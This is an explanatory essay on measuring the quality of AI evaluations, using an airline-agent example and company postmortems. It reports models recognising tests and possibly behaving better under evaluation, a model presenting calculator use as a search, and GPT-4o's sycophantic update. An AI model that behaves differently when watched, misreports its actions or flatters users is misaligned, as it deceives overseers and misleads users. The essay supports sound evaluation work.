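The simulation did less well against the assumption that nothing would change. For GPT-5.4, its estimates were better for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but no better on average. An airline should compare its own predictions with this assumption too, because a prediction is only useful if it is more accurate than last month's failure rate.

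The largest error involved "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live system. When they removed those differences, the largest remaining error was a factor of about 2.5.

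Agents are harder to simulate because their tools change things. An airline can't let an untested agent cancel real bookings to see what it does. For 120,000 runs of its internal coding agents, OpenAI had another model imitate the tools' replies. When the imitating model had no extra information, a model trying to identify the real run chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. When the imitating model had the original run, the code, past tool replies and read-only access to some services, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to chance.

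The method can't replace tests of rare disasters, because OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. It also simulates only one reply at a time and assumes that people will use the new model much as they used the old one. Companies without suitable records can use public conversations instead, but less accurately. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with a public dataset from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75 with recent private data.

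### Agents that recognise a test

A test result supports a prediction about real use only if the agent behaves in about the same way in both. An agent that can recognise a test may not. Suppose the airline's agent recognises 90% of its tests and mishandles 1% of the requests that it takes for tests and 10% of the others. Its measured failure rate is

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%.

If it mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, its failure rate in use is about 9.6%, five times as high.

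Models can often distinguish tests from real use. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether transcripts came from tests. It classified 99% to 100% of the transcripts from six groups of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. It seemed to rely mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions.

A model that can recognise a test doesn't necessarily behave differently in one. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 26.8% of transcripts from tests of scheming, which check whether a model secretly works against its developers, and in none from ordinary tests of coding and mathematics. The risk that a model changes its behaviour when it recognises a test is therefore probably greatest in tests of honesty and safety, where it has the most to gain from appearing well behaved.

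Richard and colleagues describe the general problem as a gap in an argument. A company can have a clear claim about its system and good test evidence, but no reason to think the evidence applies when the system is in use. To narrow the gap, the airline can base its test tasks on real customers' messages and check whether the agent fails more often in live conversations than in similar tests.

### OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update

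In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The company completed the release on Friday 25 April, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the old version on Monday.

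OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company's checks did not stop the release of a sycophantic update. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. None of the tests used for release decisions tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later said this was "the wrong call".

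The failure belongs mainly to the "not tested" class, though it also involved some overruling. A coverage check could have revealed the gap beforehand, because OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy and staff had discussed the risk. A list of behaviours based on those rules would have included sycophancy, with no test for it.

The trial with users also had a weakness, because OpenAI judged it by the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users that it had added to the model's training. A model that had learned to please raters would do well in such a trial. The airline would have the same problem if it trained its agent to get high customer ratings and then used those ratings to decide whether refunds were correct.

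It's harder to say whether OpenAI should have acted on the testers' unease. They had worried about tone and style but hadn't named sycophancy. If testers had also felt that something was off before many launches that went well, their unease was weak evidence. A record of such warnings and what followed would show how seriously to take the next one. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking launches over such behaviour, even when the evidence is qualitative.

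### Anthropic's degraded responses in 2025

Between August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's computing systems made some of Claude's answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes them:

- A routing error sent some requests to servers set up for much longer conversations. It affected 0.8% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4, at first and 16% in the worst hour.
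- A configuration error occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious mistakes into code.
- A compiler fault sometimes made the system discard the most likely next word.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Engineers also had limited access to users' conversations for privacy reasons, and the first complaints looked like ordinary variation in feedback. Anthropic concluded that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations.

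Planting faults could have shown that the evaluations weren't sensitive enough. Only hindsight would suggest planting a fault that produces stray Thai characters, but the third fault was more predictable. In December 2024, Anthropic had worked around a similar fault that made the system drop the most likely word. It could have planted that fault in a copy of the system and checked whether its evaluations detected it. In late August 2025, its engineers removed the workaround, which exposed the deeper fault.

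The routing error was hard to detect partly because of where the tests ran. A test on a separate server can't reveal that live requests are going to the wrong place. Even on the live system, the error would have been hard to detect early on. If every misrouted request had failed, a pass rate of 90% would have fallen by only 0.7 points, which takes about 31,000 independent trials on each side of the comparison to detect. On the same assumption, the fall at the worst point would have been 14 points, which takes about 113. Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and decided to run evaluations continuously on its live systems.

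### Three faults in Claude Code in 2026

In March and April 2026, three changes made Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, worse for some users. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use of the product reproduced the problems at first. The changes correspond roughly to the three classes:

| Change | What happened before release | Class | Measure that might have shown the gap |
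|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | Tests found slightly worse results and much shorter waits | Reported but overruled | Record of accepted warnings |
| Fault that kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning | Code reviews, automated tests and staff use missed it | Not tested | Coverage of idle sessions |
| Limits on the length of replies | Weeks of testing found no decline | Tested but passed | Detection rate for faults in instructions |

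The first change was a deliberate trade-off that users disliked, so better tests might not have altered the decision. Anthropic reversed the change after about a month.

The second fault appeared only after a session had been idle for more than an hour. This gap in testing was foreseeable, because the change was designed for those sessions. A test might still have missed the fault, because two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, one by hiding it in most sessions.

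For the third change, Anthropic later removed individual lines from the instructions and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both models tested. If the set was large, a drop in one evaluation could be due to chance, although seeing it in both models makes that less likely. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes the instructions.

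Users noticed the problem first in all three company cases. Companies rarely publish accounts of failures that nobody noticed, so these cases can't show how common each class is.

### How people can game the measures

Ulurmak and Kurban apply Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target, to tests of AI. It applies to meta-metrics too. If the airline pays a bonus for them, staff can improve each one without improving the tests:

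| Measure | How to improve the figure without better tests | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Add trivial tasks, or delete untested rules from the list | Require a reason and a second signature for every deletion |
| Detection rate | Plant easy faults, or call missed faults harmless | Let outsiders choose the faults and judge which are harmless |
| Stability | Keep only tasks that every agent passes | Report how many tasks still separate agents |
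| Separation of agents | Add impossible tasks that only luck can pass | Have employees attempt the tasks |
| Escaped failures | Stop looking, or blame the customer | Check random conversations |
| Prediction error | Give ranges too wide to be wrong | Report the width of the range and compare with "no change" |

Adding easy faults can raise a suite's detection rate a lot without any change to the tests. The airline's suite catches 9 of 18 planted faults, or 50%. If the team added 12 faults that any test would catch, the suite would catch 21 of 30, or 70%. Similarly, the tests first reached 27 of the 60 policy rules, and deleting 15 untested rules from the list would have raised coverage from 45% to 60%.

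Even when nobody cheats, the test suite with the highest detection rate among several may have come first by luck, just as the agent with the highest score may have. Running the suite on a new set of faults would show whether it did.

The airline can make coverage harder to game by counting a rule as tested only if the suite also catches a fault planted in that rule. A trivial task then doesn't add to coverage. With three tasks per rule and five trials of each, checking 60 rules takes 900 trials. Outsiders should still choose some of the faults, because a team could plant an obvious one in every rule.

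### Independent testers and their costs

Having different people write the tests and develop the agent makes it harder for developers to tune the agent to the tests. It also takes more time, because the airline needs a second person who understands the fare rules, and that person may not know that the agent loses track of long conversations. Developers can suggest tasks based on such weaknesses, as long as they don't see the hidden tasks or decide what counts as a pass.

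Outsiders can also run fault drills. METR (2026) reported in March that an exercise against Anthropic's system for monitoring agents had found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic had since fixed. Outsiders need access to confidential systems, employees' time and somebody to act on what they find.

Embedded assessors, who work inside a company for weeks or months, go further. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started to receive access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, and that Anthropic can require redactions of some sensitive findings.

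OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November, with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. The work of Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, comes closest to a review of an evaluation function. From early December, its staff have six weeks to examine the scope and quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms:

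- Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI pays for the computing.
- OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access.
- OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Transluce can report which requests OpenAI refused and whether this affected its conclusions.
- A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full report.

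Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) similarly reports that the programme looks much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Apollo Research has a longer pilot, with six people for four months. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to publicly explain the limits on Apollo's work an essential part of the agreement.

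METR's first results from Anthropic show both the value and the limits of such access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models were low. Unlike Anthropic, however, it thought the models had plausibly crossed one of the company's early-warning thresholds, a conclusion outsiders could hardly have reached from public information. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgment on much of it.

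These terms are still better than some earlier ones. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post before publication.

Access also achieves little if nobody has to act on the findings, as Apollo Research points out in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). An airline probably can't afford resident assessors, but it could exchange testers with another company for a few days a year and require a written answer to each finding.

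### What official rules ask for

Three well-known sets of rules and guidance deal with the quality of evaluations, but none sets a minimum for coverage, detection rate or any other measure of a test suite.

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) commit to evaluating their most capable models rigorously. The results should be reproducible, free of errors caused by the method, and informative about behaviour outside the test. Signatories also commit to giving evaluators enough time and resources and, in many cases, to using independent outside evaluators. The code is voluntary, and its safety chapter is for the developers of such models, so it wouldn't cover an airline that only uses one.

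NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) comes closest to recommending meta-metrics. It advises organisations to evaluate and document how effective their testing measures and processes are, and to involve independent people or internal experts who weren't front-line developers in regular assessments. The framework is also voluntary, and it leaves the choice of measures to the organisation.

US banking supervisors gave more specific advice in SR 11-7, their 2011 guidance on model risk, which covers quantitative models such as those that estimate whether borrowers will repay. They advised banks to compare a model's forecasts with actual outcomes, monitor the model in use and review it at least once a year. They also advised banks to have people with enough independence, expertise and influence challenge the model and get problems fixed. Comparing forecasts with outcomes is essentially the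 airline's check on predicted failure rates, although the supervisors didn't extend it to planted faults or saturation.

### A one-page review sheet

Richard and colleagues recommend setting a condition under which test evidence expires and assigning an owner to any remaining uncertainty. The airline's sheet therefore names one person for each measure, and if a warning sign is unexplained, results from the affected part of the suite no longer count towards a release. The airline chose the thresholds itself.

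| Measure | Evidence | Warning sign | Person who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Rules reached by at least one trial | A severe rule has no test | Lead test author |
| Unlisted behaviour | Types seen only once in 400 conversations | Chance of a new type above 5% | Owner of the behaviour list |
| Detection rate | Planted faults, some chosen by outsiders | The suite misses a fault it used to catch | Lead test author |
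| Stability | Frozen reference agent, five trials per task | Score changes by 3 points | Test engineer |
| Grader's accuracy | 200 stored transcripts with agreed verdicts | 10 more of the 100 agreed failures pass | Head of grading |
| Separation of agents | Paired results of recent candidates | Two rounds without a clear difference | Lead test author |
| Escaped failures | Complaints and random conversations, by class | A severe failure, or the same cause twice | Head of customer service |
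| Prediction | Failure rates written down before release | Difference from observed rate larger than chance explains | Head of testing |
| Effect on decisions | Release record and secret drills | A release goes ahead despite a failed severe test | Chief operating officer |
| Independence | Date of the last outside drill, and replies to its findings | No drill for a year, or a finding without a reply | Internal auditor |
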